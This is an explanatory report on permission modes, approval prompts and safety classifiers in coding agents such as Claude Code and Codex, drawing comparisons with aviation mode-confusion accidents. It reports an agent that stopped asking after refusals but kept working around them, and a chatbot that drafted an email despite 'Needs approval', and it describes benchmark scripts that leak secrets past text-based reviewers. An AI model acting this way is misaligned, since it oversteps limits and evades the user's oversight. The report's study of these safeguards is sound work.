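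In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside broad allow rules, including those for all shell commands, all commands for a language such as Python, and any new subagent. Anthropic says the settings files don't change and the rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

As a result, switching to manual mode can remove a check. Suppose the user once saved a rule allowing every Python command. In auto mode, the classifier reviews each Python script the agent wants to run. If the user becomes worried and switches to manual, the saved rule takes effect again and the next script runs without review. The user has to approve file edits that auto mode would have allowed, but nobody reviews a script that could change the same files.

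Many users have such rules. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had created a rule allowing some shell command, 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for languages such as Python that were almost as broad. The last two percentages may refer to all active users or only to those with rules, so the affected share could be nearly half or about a quarter. These users would need to delete the broad rules or add a deny rule, which applies in every mode, before relying on manual mode to regain control.

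In auto mode, the classifier enforces limits that the user states in conversation. For example, it blocks a push if the user has said "don't push". Claude Code doesn't store these limits as rules, so the classifier's protection ends when the session leaves auto mode. In manual mode, Claude Code normally asks for approval before pushing. In bypass mode, only the model's own compliance with the user's instruction prevents the push.

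Some of a user's answers to permission prompts still apply after the mode changes. In auto mode, Claude Code asks for permission the first time the agent uses its file tools to read something outside the working directory. If the user chooses to block such reads "from now on", Claude Code saves a setting that applies in every mode and every later session, even though it asked only because the session was in auto mode.

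A different problem arises when the user switches modes while the classifier is still reviewing a command. If the classifier's approval still counted after a switch to manual, the command could run just after the user had taken back control. Claude Code therefore discards the verdict if the new mode would not have used the classifier for that command, and Anthropic says it prompts the user instead. In don't ask mode, it denies the action. After a switch from auto to plan, the verdict can presumably stand, because plan mode normally uses the classifier for shell commands too. None of this affects a command that is already running.

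Messages can also be waiting when the mode changes. Claude Code lets a user's sessions send messages to one another, and in bypass mode it normally holds an incoming message until the user approves it. If the user leaves bypass mode, Claude Code checks the held messages against its ordinary rules and delivers those that pass, so the agent may receive new input just as the user tightens its permissions.

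### Permission changes during a running Codex task

In the Codex terminal app, the user changes permissions with `/permissions`. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* says that Codex announces the new policy and that "future actions" follow it. "Future actions" could start with the next command in the current task, or only with the next task.

According to OpenAI's April 2026 description of the interface behind the Codex editor extension, a program can supply a new sandbox setting when it starts a turn, and that setting becomes the default for later turns. The program can also send extra instructions while the agent is working, but it can't include a new sandbox setting with them. So a sandbox change made through this interface has to wait for the next turn, unless the program interrupts the current one.

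The terminal app can also delay a change. If the user types a command during a task and presses Tab, Codex queues it until the turn ends. A user who queues `/permissions` this way won't see the menu until the agent has finished, so the permissions stay the same until then. Codex makes `/plan` unavailable while a task is running, which at least prevents the user from believing that the agent has stopped editing.

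*Default Permissions, Auto-review, and Full Access in Codex*, an independent guide from Time Columns, warns that a mode change may not reach a task already in progress. In its example, the user selects Full access but Codex keeps asking for approval. This is thin evidence, since the guide gives no test results, but it is consistent with how the interface attaches settings to turns.

A delay in loosening permissions is only a nuisance. But if the user switches from "Full access" to "Ask for approval" and the current turn keeps its old settings, the agent can continue without a sandbox or any review while the menu shows the stricter choice. OpenAI's documentation doesn't establish that this happens in every Codex app. Until the documentation rules it out, the safer procedure is to interrupt the task, change the permissions, confirm them with `/status`, and then let the agent resume.

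According to OpenAI, turning on a mode in the ChatGPT desktop app's settings only adds it to the permissions menu. Doing so doesn't select the mode or change existing chats, though it can also look like a switch.

### Five switches in one session

The table shows how Claude Code would handle three actions after each mode switch in an example session. Auto mode is available and bypass is not enabled. The user starts the session in manual mode with a launch option and has one saved rule, which allows every Python command. The push in the table is an ordinary push to the branch the agent is working on.

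| Event | Mode afterwards | Edit to a project file | Python script | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session starts | Manual | Prompt | Runs under the saved rule | Prompt |
| 1. User presses Shift+Tab | Accept edits | Runs | Runs under the saved rule | Prompt |
| 2. User presses Shift+Tab | Plan | Refused | Goes to the classifier, or runs under the saved rule | Goes to the classifier |
| 3. User approves the plan and chooses auto mode | Auto | Runs | Goes to the classifier | Goes to the classifier |
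| 4. User presses Shift+Tab while the classifier is checking a push | Manual | Prompt | Runs under the saved rule | Prompt |
| 5. User answers "Yes, and switch to auto mode" | Auto | Runs | Goes to the classifier | This push runs; later ones go to the classifier |

It is unclear whether the rule allowing Python still applies in plan mode, because Anthropic describes setting broad rules aside only when a session enters auto mode. If it does, a script could change project files even though Claude Code refuses direct edits.

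At the fourth switch, the classifier may have been about to allow the push, but Claude Code discards its verdict and asks the user. Answering "Yes" runs the push and leaves the session in manual mode. The longer answer also runs the push, but it lets the agent edit project files without asking from then on, so the user gives up the control they have just taken back.

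## How people use approval prompts and why they turn them off

Switching back to manual mode protects users only if they read the prompts that follow. The prompt shows only the command, so to answer properly, a user has to work out what it would do on this particular machine and whether they want that. They were probably thinking about something else when the prompt appeared. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users are pursuing their own goal and supervising the agent at the same time.

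The text of a command can also fail to show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and linked 105 of them to failures of user review. In 31 cases the prompt gave users too little information. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, which spared them hundreds of prompts per session.

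Adding approval prompts doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second guard's routine requests use up attention that the reviewer needs for the dangerous one. Reviewers also disagree about which actions are dangerous. Their agreement on 125 agent actions was only 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

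### Approval rates and how users avoid prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In March, it had reported 93%. Users approve only 61% of the plans that the agent presents.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through without reading. That may be right, but careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. Codex's automated reviewer, Auto-review, approved 99% of the requests it received in OpenAI's snapshot, and boredom can't explain that rate.

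The gap between commands and plans is better evidence, though the two refusals mean different things, since rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a better one. A plan also describes the agent's direction in ordinary language, which a single shell command rarely does, and direction is what developers most want to check. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked why they intervene, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51% said it had changed more than they requested, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

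Many users choose to see fewer prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. The share of users with saved rules for shell commands was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Engineers who explain why they turn off approval prompts mostly complain about interruptions. For *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's own site, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed customers who were happy with auto mode. One was Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who often runs three or four sessions at once. Before auto mode existed, Zhou had begun building a substitute in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. A developer in an independent study, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno,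 Gao and colleagues, 2026), similarly said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

Users who turn prompts off may still supervise the agent. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They seem to have moved from checking each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in. This is reasonable while somebody is watching, but a user who has left the desk can't interrupt the agent, which worked for more than forty minutes in the longest sessions.

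### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran the largest direct test of whether people notice a dangerous request. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything harmful. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

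Testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands were stopped by both, by only the testers, by only the classifier, and by neither.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
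| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught six dangerous commands that the classifier missed (top row). If these testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but some of it could have another cause. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were the fastest clickers, they may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared.

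Fatigue also can't explain the early figure. Testers approved about five in six dangerous commands while they were still fresh, only somewhat fewer than when they were tired.

With more than a thousand testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. The larger problem is that it may not apply to developers at work. The testers were not working on their own code, had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, and may mostly have wanted to finish. A developer with a real customer database open would presumably read more carefully, though nobody has measured how much. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and published the study to support making auto mode the default. It didn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so the study can't show how well they distinguished safe commands from unsafe ones.

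The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which favours a classifier that judges commands by their text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested commands whose text doesn't reveal the harm. In one task, the agent runs a script that came with the project and looks like a routine check, but the script reads a file of secrets and tries to send it out. On one benchmark, harm occurred in 14.8% to 18.8% of tasks with five approval systems that judge by text, compared with 19.7% with no approval. On a second benchmark, harm occurred in 62.7% of tasks with Claude Code's classifier, but in only 6.9% when it was replaced with a system that also receives a report of the command's observed effects.

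*Shall We Approve?* introduces that replacement system, so its findings may be biased in the system's favour. Still, the result shows that the 89% depends heavily on the danger being visible. People reading the same text at an approval prompt would also have had little chance of catching these scripts.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live production database.

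Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This doesn't show that manual approval caused more harm. Auto mode was still optional in those months, so users chose their own modes, perhaps according to risk. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure, and then checks each tool call by hand. If many users do the same, manually approved sessions will include more of the work that can damage a production database, however well people review it.

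A second problem is that the percentages describe only flagged sessions, and the pipeline may flag the two modes differently. For instance, if a blocked action makes a session more likely to be flagged, the auto group would contain more sessions in which the classifier had already prevented the harm. That would lower the group's percentage without making auto mode any safer. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar users and tasks to each mode.

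Serious harm also occurred in the manual group, where a person had the chance to refuse, so asking for approval does not always prevent it.

### How developers describe their own habits

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. When a request would write, delete or gain extra privileges, 76.6% said they look more closely, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. A third said they had become less careful over time.

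These answers are hard to reconcile with the tester study. People who look harder at deletions should catch more than one in seven clearly dangerous commands. Practitioners probably overrate their own care and also take more care in their own projects than paid testers do in someone else's, but a survey can't show how much each contributes to the discrepancy.

Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven kinds of agent action, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely as the rest to often approve at least one kind without close review (61% compared with 67%), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

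Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who approve freely may run into more problems, so this is no reason to think that warnings backfire, but it gives little support to relying on them.

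Approvals are also weak evidence of what a user wants. Salerno and colleagues found people approving because they were tired or had a deadline, and caution against software that learns a user's preferences from repeated clicks on "allow". The same caution applies to a "don't ask again" rule saved in a hurry.

It can also be unclear how much a refusal covers. One interviewee, using Codex in a mode where it should have asked for permission, refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee believed it had worked around the refusals and couldn't tell whether its new approach respected them. The harness applies a refusal to one action, but the user may have meant to rule out the whole approach.

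### Rules set in advance and more informative prompts

One alternative is to let users decide beforehand what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass.

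One group answered a prompt for every action. A second group answered prompts for only the ten actions a model picked out, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and then answered prompts wherever the rule was "ask".

The group that wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 60% for the group that answered every prompt and 54% for the group with model review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They then approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% for people who answered every prompt. Yan's data don't show why, but writing a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

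People in all three groups felt highly in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor test of a permission system. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, though it looks cautious. For private data, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", even though "never" would have blocked every unwanted action in the study with no downside.

An approval setting can also fail to prompt the user. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even with "Needs approval" selected. When they asked why, the chatbot answered that it had inferred permission from their request. Users who rely on the setting could assume that nothing has happened when they see no prompt.

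Even the weakest group of Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants had at most 18 prompts, in plain language, about matters anyone can judge, such as reading someone's bank transactions. The actions were too different for a direct comparison, but the 13.6% is clearly not a fixed limit on human attention.

Better prompts may help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless until the reviewer knows what came before. In its example, a user says an outside auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the prompt alone gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

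Eighty volunteers, 20 for each design, made 960 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

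Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the relevant facts. The last step only rearranged those facts. It may have helped, but the study was too small to rule out that it had no effect. Half of the requests were malicious, which would keep any reviewer alert, whereas a developer might see one bad command in thousands.

The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer. A hundred prompts would take 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the consequence summary. Few developers would put up with that delay for every command, so prompts this detailed suit only a small number of important decisions.

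### When to review by hand

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue for keeping people involved in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. They found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined. Their best argument is that even a more capable reviewing model can't recover facts that nobody gave it. The instruction "Fix this bug", for example, doesn't specify which files matter or how much risk is acceptable. They add that hostile text able to mislead the agent might also mislead the reviewing model.

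Claude Code's classifier weakens another of their arguments. They counted no product, as of April 2026, that relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent, and concluded that industry had rejected the approach. The classifier does much the same thing and was already in use by then.

There is still a good reason to ask the user, who is the one person who knows what they agreed to. Most of the classifier misses that Anthropic examined at launch were mistakes about this. But the user's knowledge helps only if they read the prompt, and Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can keep doing so. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervising an automated system wears down the attention and skill it requires. Much of their evidence comes from older forms of automation and from other uses of AI. Results from Anthropic's testers support the claim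 about attention within one session, but the study was too short to show whether people lose skill.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent needs authority to act. They recommend asking reviewers for fewer decisions, grouping related changes for review, giving reviewers breaks, and planting known errors to check whether they notice. Anthropic's swapped prompt was one such planted error. A company could run the same test on its own developers in their own projects, which would remove the main weakness of Anthropic's study. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring can easily become workplace surveillance.

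Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode for everything. In March, it wrote that moving to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Its August announcement still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. At Nuro, Zhou uses auto mode for all of his own coding, but when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he turns it off and checks each review before it goes out.

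Reviewing by hand this way makes better use of the user's attention than approving every test run, because there are few prompts and the user has a reason to read them. However, it adds a mode change just before the riskiest part of the work.

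## How people lose track of the mode in aircraft, ships, cars and coding agents

Airline pilots also deal with many mode changes during the approach to a runway, one of the riskiest parts of their work. In a 1995 paper, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how pilots work with automation, argued that the older idea of a mode error was too narrow for a modern cockpit. The text editors that Norman wrote about changed mode only when the user pressed a key, so the user had to act before anything could go wrong. An autopilot can change mode without a command, for example when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude, and then fly in the new mode for a long time, so a pilot who doesn't notice the change can make a serious error by doing nothing.

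Sarter and Woods used the term mode awareness for the ability to track what an automated system is doing and anticipate what it will do next. They tested it with 20 airline pilots flying a simulated trip. When the pilots had to abandon a takeoff, 13 of them didn't realise that the autothrottle was still automatically controlling engine power. Only four handled the automation completely correctly, and one of those was following a standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. Some of the others could describe the settings accurately afterwards but hadn't used that knowledge at the time.

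Sarter and Woods designed the trip to expose gaps in knowledge, so their results don't give an error rate for ordinary flights. Other evidence suggests the problem is common. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) cites an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots, in which 73% said they had selected a wrong mode by accident and 61% said the automation still surprised them at times. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes the ATA, a US airline association, calling for near-term action to prevent "commonly occurring" mode errors. Professional training and a display of the current mode don't prevent all of these errors.

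### Six design features that lead to mode confusion

In 1997, software safety researcher Nancy Leveson and her colleagues listed six software design features that can lead people to mistake the mode. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues later searched for these features in a model of an airliner's descent software, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*. They based the model on a real aircraft's manual but invented much of the detail, so their examples illustrate the features but don't describe faults in that aircraft.

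- A misread interface: the same display or control means different things in different modes. In one airliner that Sarter and Woods describe, pilots enter a vertical speed and a descent angle in the same window, and the two numbers look almost alike.
- Inconsistent behaviour: the system handles similar situations differently. In the model, a message that the aircraft is too fast requires the pilot to apply the speed brakes. A message that it is too slow requires nothing, because the software adds power itself.
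- An indirect mode change, such as Claude Code's fallback to approval prompts. In the model, the software stops a descent if the aircraft goes too fast, while the mode display stays the same.
- A limit on the operator's authority: the system restricts or ignores a command, often for safety. Pilots can go wrong if they don't know about the limit, or if they rely on it in a mode that doesn't have it.
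- A side effect: an action has a second result that the person didn't expect, such as changing the mode while entering a new altitude.
- Poor feedback: the system doesn't show its current mode or warn of a coming change. Joshi and colleagues use the term hidden mode for a state in which the system responds differently but nothing on the display reveals it.

The six categories overlap, and nobody has measured how much each one raises the chance of an error. Designers can still use them as a checklist before an accident happens.

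### Five accidents

In each of these accidents, investigators or researchers concluded that the crew had misunderstood what an automated system was doing.

| Accident | What the crew believed | Actual mode | What they missed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Airlines 605, Bangalore, 1990 | The descent mode had not changed | Open descent, with the engines at idle | A new label on the mode display | The aircraft crashed short of the runway; 92 people died |
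| Air Inter 148, near Strasbourg, 1992 | Probably that they had set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees | Vertical speed mode, descending at 3,300 feet per minute | The label showing which kind of value they had entered | The aircraft hit a mountain; 87 people died |
| China Airlines 140, Nagoya, 1994 | Pushing on the controls would override the autopilot | Go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway | The autopilot was adjusting the tail against them | The aircraft stalled; 264 people died |
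| Asiana 214, San Francisco, 2013 | The autothrottle was maintaining the speed | Hold mode, in which the autothrottle doesn't control speed | The label "HOLD" and the falling airspeed | The aircraft hit a seawall; three people died |
| USS John S. McCain, near Singapore, 2017 | The ship had lost its steering | Steering worked, but from a different station | Which station had control | The destroyer collided with a tanker; ten sailors died |

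Asiana 214 provides the best evidence of what a crew believed, because all three pilots in the cockpit survived. Roger Cox, who investigated the crash for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), writes that each expected the autothrottle to engage automatically and maintain the approach speed.

The aircraft was too high as it neared the runway. According to the NTSB, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode to descend faster, but the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system, so it began to climb. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the engine controls back to idle, which had the side effect of putting the autothrottle into hold mode. After that, no automatic system was keeping the aircraft from slowing down too much. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01* (2014) attributes the error to the pilot's inaccurate understanding of how the autopilot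 and autothrottle interact.

A second pilot was supposed to monitor the approach. AIN's *Asiana 214*, an aviation trade article, suggests, based on the timing, that this pilot "most likely" missed an earlier mode change while waiting for the aircraft to slow enough to extend the flaps. The crew also came close to restoring automatic speed control by accident. Switching off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, would have reset the autothrottle, but they were never both off at once.

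Asiana and Boeing disagreed about the cause. The airline blamed the autothrottle's design and a low-speed warning that came too late, while Boeing said the crew could have noticed "numerous cues" (AIN, 2014). Both could be right. The pilot flying told investigators that he believed the autothrottle was "always working", even in hold (UPI, 2013). If so, reading the mode label correctly would not have prevented the crash, because he misunderstood what the mode did. The NTSB blamed the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of airspeed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB also listed the automation's complexity, and inadequate explanations of it in manuals and training, as factors that made a mode error more likely.

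On the USS John S. McCain, the confusion was about who had control. The destroyer's steering system was in backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers between stations. According to NTSB findings reprinted by the boating magazine PassageMaker, a neighbouring station "likely" took over steering without any action by the helmsman. The investigators inferred how this transfer happened. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* states more definitely that steering was available throughout, but the helmsman believed it had failed.

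The crew's attempts to regain control added to the danger. The two propeller shafts were running at different speeds, which turned the ship further to the left. According to the Naval Safety Command, a sailor at the steering station in the stern then took over without knowing that the rudder setting there was 33 degrees left, and the rudder swung hard left. Pressing one emergency button on the bridge would have returned steering to the helm, and the NTSB concluded that this would probably have prevented the collision.

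The NTSB named the probable cause as poor oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed backup manual mode as a contributing factor and criticised the decision to reconfigure the ship's controls so close to other vessels. A developer who changes modes just before a production deployment takes a similar risk, but can usually postpone the deployment until they have checked the mode. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts a risk analysis method that covers organizations and safety culture as well as people and software, which suits an accident like this one.

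The mode errors in the other three accidents are less certain. At Bangalore, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Within that range, selecting a lower altitude also switches the aircraft to open descent. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't know the aircraft was so close to the target, so he had no reason to expect a mode change. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover because the engines were idling.

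The misread number is the leading explanation for the Strasbourg crash, but neither pilot survived to confirm it, and French investigators also considered a fault in the control panel. Endsley, a specialist in situation awareness, lists the crash only as a "possible" mode awareness error. At Nagoya, the captain noticed that the aircraft was in go-around mode and told the first officer, but Japanese investigators concluded that the crew didn't understand the mode well enough, including what happens when a pilot pushes against the autopilot.

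### Drivers taking back control

Drivers of cars with automated driving features also need time to take back control. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to do this when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when the drivers had nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest needed more than 20 seconds in both cases, so a system designed around the typical driver would leave some people too little time.

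These times begin with a request to take over, so the driver has been told about the change. A driver who doesn't realise that the assistance is off may not react until the car drifts. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US cars. According to the recall notice filed with the US road safety regulator, a crash was more likely if a driver failed to recognise that Autosteer, a steering assistance feature, was cancelled or not engaged.

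### The same features in coding agents

Coding agents have no comparable accident investigations, but their documentation contains examples of all six features. Claude Code has the most examples here mainly because Anthropic documents its modes in detail, so having more examples doesn't mean it is worse than other agents.

The clearest case of poor feedback involves Remote Control, which lets a user follow and direct a session on their own computer from a phone or web browser. Before version 2.1.202, some sessions didn't report their permission mode to the app, so the app could show the wrong mode. Anthropic says only the label was wrong. The harness still used the actual mode to decide when to prompt, and those prompts appeared in the app.

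That limits the harm when the actual mode is stricter than the label. If the actual mode is looser, the user waits for prompts that never come. According to Anthropic's September 2026 documentation, part of this problem remained after the fix, because a session never reports bypass mode to the app. Suppose a user sees "Manual" on the phone, switches the session to bypass at the computer, and leaves. The phone still shows "Manual". When no approval requests arrive, the user could easily conclude that the agent is doing nothing risky, although it is running nearly everything without review. Anthropic doesn't report any damage from this.

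The app's menu also uses the label "Accept edits" for two different modes. In a cloud session it means manual mode, but in a Remote Control session it means the actual accept edits mode, which lets the agent delete project files without asking. Someone who learned the label in the cloud could therefore expect a prompt before the agent deletes files on their own computer and not get one.

Other labels are similar even though their modes work differently. In a terminal, manual mode and plan mode share a pause symbol, and the other four modes share a double arrow. Don't ask mode and bypass mode are near opposites but have the same symbol, though the words beside it differ. In Anthropic's extension for VS Code, accept edits mode appears as "Edit automatically", in the same menu as "Auto", a different mode with a different reviewer.

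Inconsistent behaviour mostly appears when a user moves between versions of the same product. In VS Code, bypass mode lasts for one conversation, but the desktop app remembers the mode for each folder. Anthropic names plan mode as the only exception. Read literally, this means a user who selects bypass once in the desktop app will get it again in the next session in that folder. If a team makes plan mode the default in a project's settings, terminal sessions follow that setting, but conversations started in VS Code ignore it.

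Starting a session with bypass mode available changes plan mode, even if the launch option used only adds bypass to the modes a user can reach with Shift+Tab, without turning it on. Commands that the agent runs while planning no longer go to the classifier or bring up the usual prompts. The status bar reads "plan mode on" either way, so a user can't tell from it which behaviour is in force and has to remember how the session started. This fits Joshi and colleagues' definition of a hidden mode.

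Some limits on the user's authority are sensible but poorly announced. Claude Code does not accept auto mode from a project's settings file, so a downloaded project can't loosen its own supervision, but the user may get no explanation. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice covers people who request auto mode and end up in manual mode "with no error". Joshi and colleagues warn that when a system silently ignores a command, the operator may assume that it worked. Here the mistake usually does little harm, because the agent stops at its first prompt, but a user who left it to work overnight would lose hours of working time.

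Indirect mode changes in coding agents are easier to follow than those in some aircraft, because most of them produce a prompt or a message. However, a user's answer about a single command can return the agent from fallback to auto mode, which is the kind of change Sarter and Woods worried about.

### Making the mode harder to forget

The simplest remedy Sarter and Woods propose is fewer modes. They recognise that companies resist this because different customers want different options. Each of Claude Code's six modes has a use, but a user who needs only manual and auto still has to pass through accept edits and plan when switching from manual to auto with Shift+Tab.

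A system can also make the user maintain a mode physically. Abigail Sellen, Gordon Kurtenbach and William Buxton tested this in 1992 with a text editor. Some people saw a visual signal of the mode, while others held down a foot pedal to stay in it. Both reduced mode errors, and the pedal worked better. A person who has to keep pressing something is constantly reminded of the mode, and the mode ends when they let go.

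Shift+Tab, by contrast, changes the mode until the user presses it again. A held key would be useless for an agent that works alone for an hour. But it could suit a short period in bypass mode, because the session would return to a safer mode as soon as the user let go of the key to do something else. Nobody appears to have tested this with coding agents, and supervising one is very different from editing with a pedal.

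The Navy also returned to physical controls after the McCain collision. It planned to start replacing the touchscreen throttles on its destroyers in 2020, according to the Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers*. Sailors had said in a survey that they preferred physical throttles. Physical throttles would make it easier to see and feel when two throttles don't match, but they wouldn't by themselves prevent an accidental transfer of steering.

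In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) offer guidance for displays in general. They recommend giving important signals a distinctive look or sound, using more than one sense, highlighting changes from the normal state, and showing current information alongside what came before. They drew these recommendations from 120 articles and revised them after feedback from 21 practitioners, but didn't measure whether following them reduces errors.

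For a coding agent, this advice would favour playing a sound when the session moves to a less restrictive mode, since the user is often looking at another window. A short history of mode changes would also help, such as a line recording that the session went from manual to auto at 14:02 because the user chose the longer answer at a prompt. Sarter and Woods suggested similar history displays for cockpits. How long a notice stays visible also matters. In a terminal, later output can push Anthropic's one-time notice about the auto mode default out of view, while in VS Code the notice stays on the new-conversation screen until the user dismisses it.

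Explaining how a system works can lead people to accept more of its mistakes. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) gave 48 people an AI writing assistant that sometimes suggested text with deliberate errors. Half watched a video about how to use it, and the other half also learned how it worked. The second group understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but accepted a higher share of flawed suggestions and wrote letters with more grammatical errors. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system made people trust it too much.

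Their earlier pilot study with eight people had the opposite result. In the group that learned only how to use the assistant, 22% of accepted suggestions contained errors, compared with 11% in the other group. Such small samples are not enough to conclude that teaching users about permission modes is harmful, but the result is a reason to check whether an explanation changes what people do as well as what they know.

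### Where the comparison with aviation fails

Airlines train pilots on a fixed set of functions and test them regularly, but a user can start a coding agent with no training, and an update may change its modes. For example, according to Anthropic's documentation, between versions 2.1.212 and 2.1.217 plan mode prompted for many commands that it otherwise sent to the classifier. A rule that a user learned from experience with those versions would soon have stopped applying.

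Some differences favour coding agents. An aircraft on approach can't stop while the crew works out which mode it is in, and the McCain's crew had only minutes. A developer can usually interrupt an agent, read the label and continue, losing little, at least before the agent has started something that can't be undone.

The most important difference is how well people can predict a system's behavior from its mode. An aircraft's mode, together with its target values, largely determines what the aircraft will do next. A trained pilot who knows the aircraft is in open descent knows that the engines will be at idle and the aircraft will keep descending. Even if a user knows that a coding agent is in auto mode, they know only that the classifier will review its risky actions. The agent still has to interpret a request such as "clean up the project", and it may delete old files, rewrite working code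 or do something the user hadn't considered. Mitchell and colleagues similarly note, in discussing testing, that nobody can list all the action sequences of a system built to work without step-by-step instructions.

Mode awareness in Sarter and Woods's full sense includes anticipating what the system will do. Even an accurate permission label cannot let users do this for a coding agent, because the label shows only which actions need approval and from whom. The agent's choice of actions depends on the model and the text it has read.

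## When a restriction exists only in the agent's instructions

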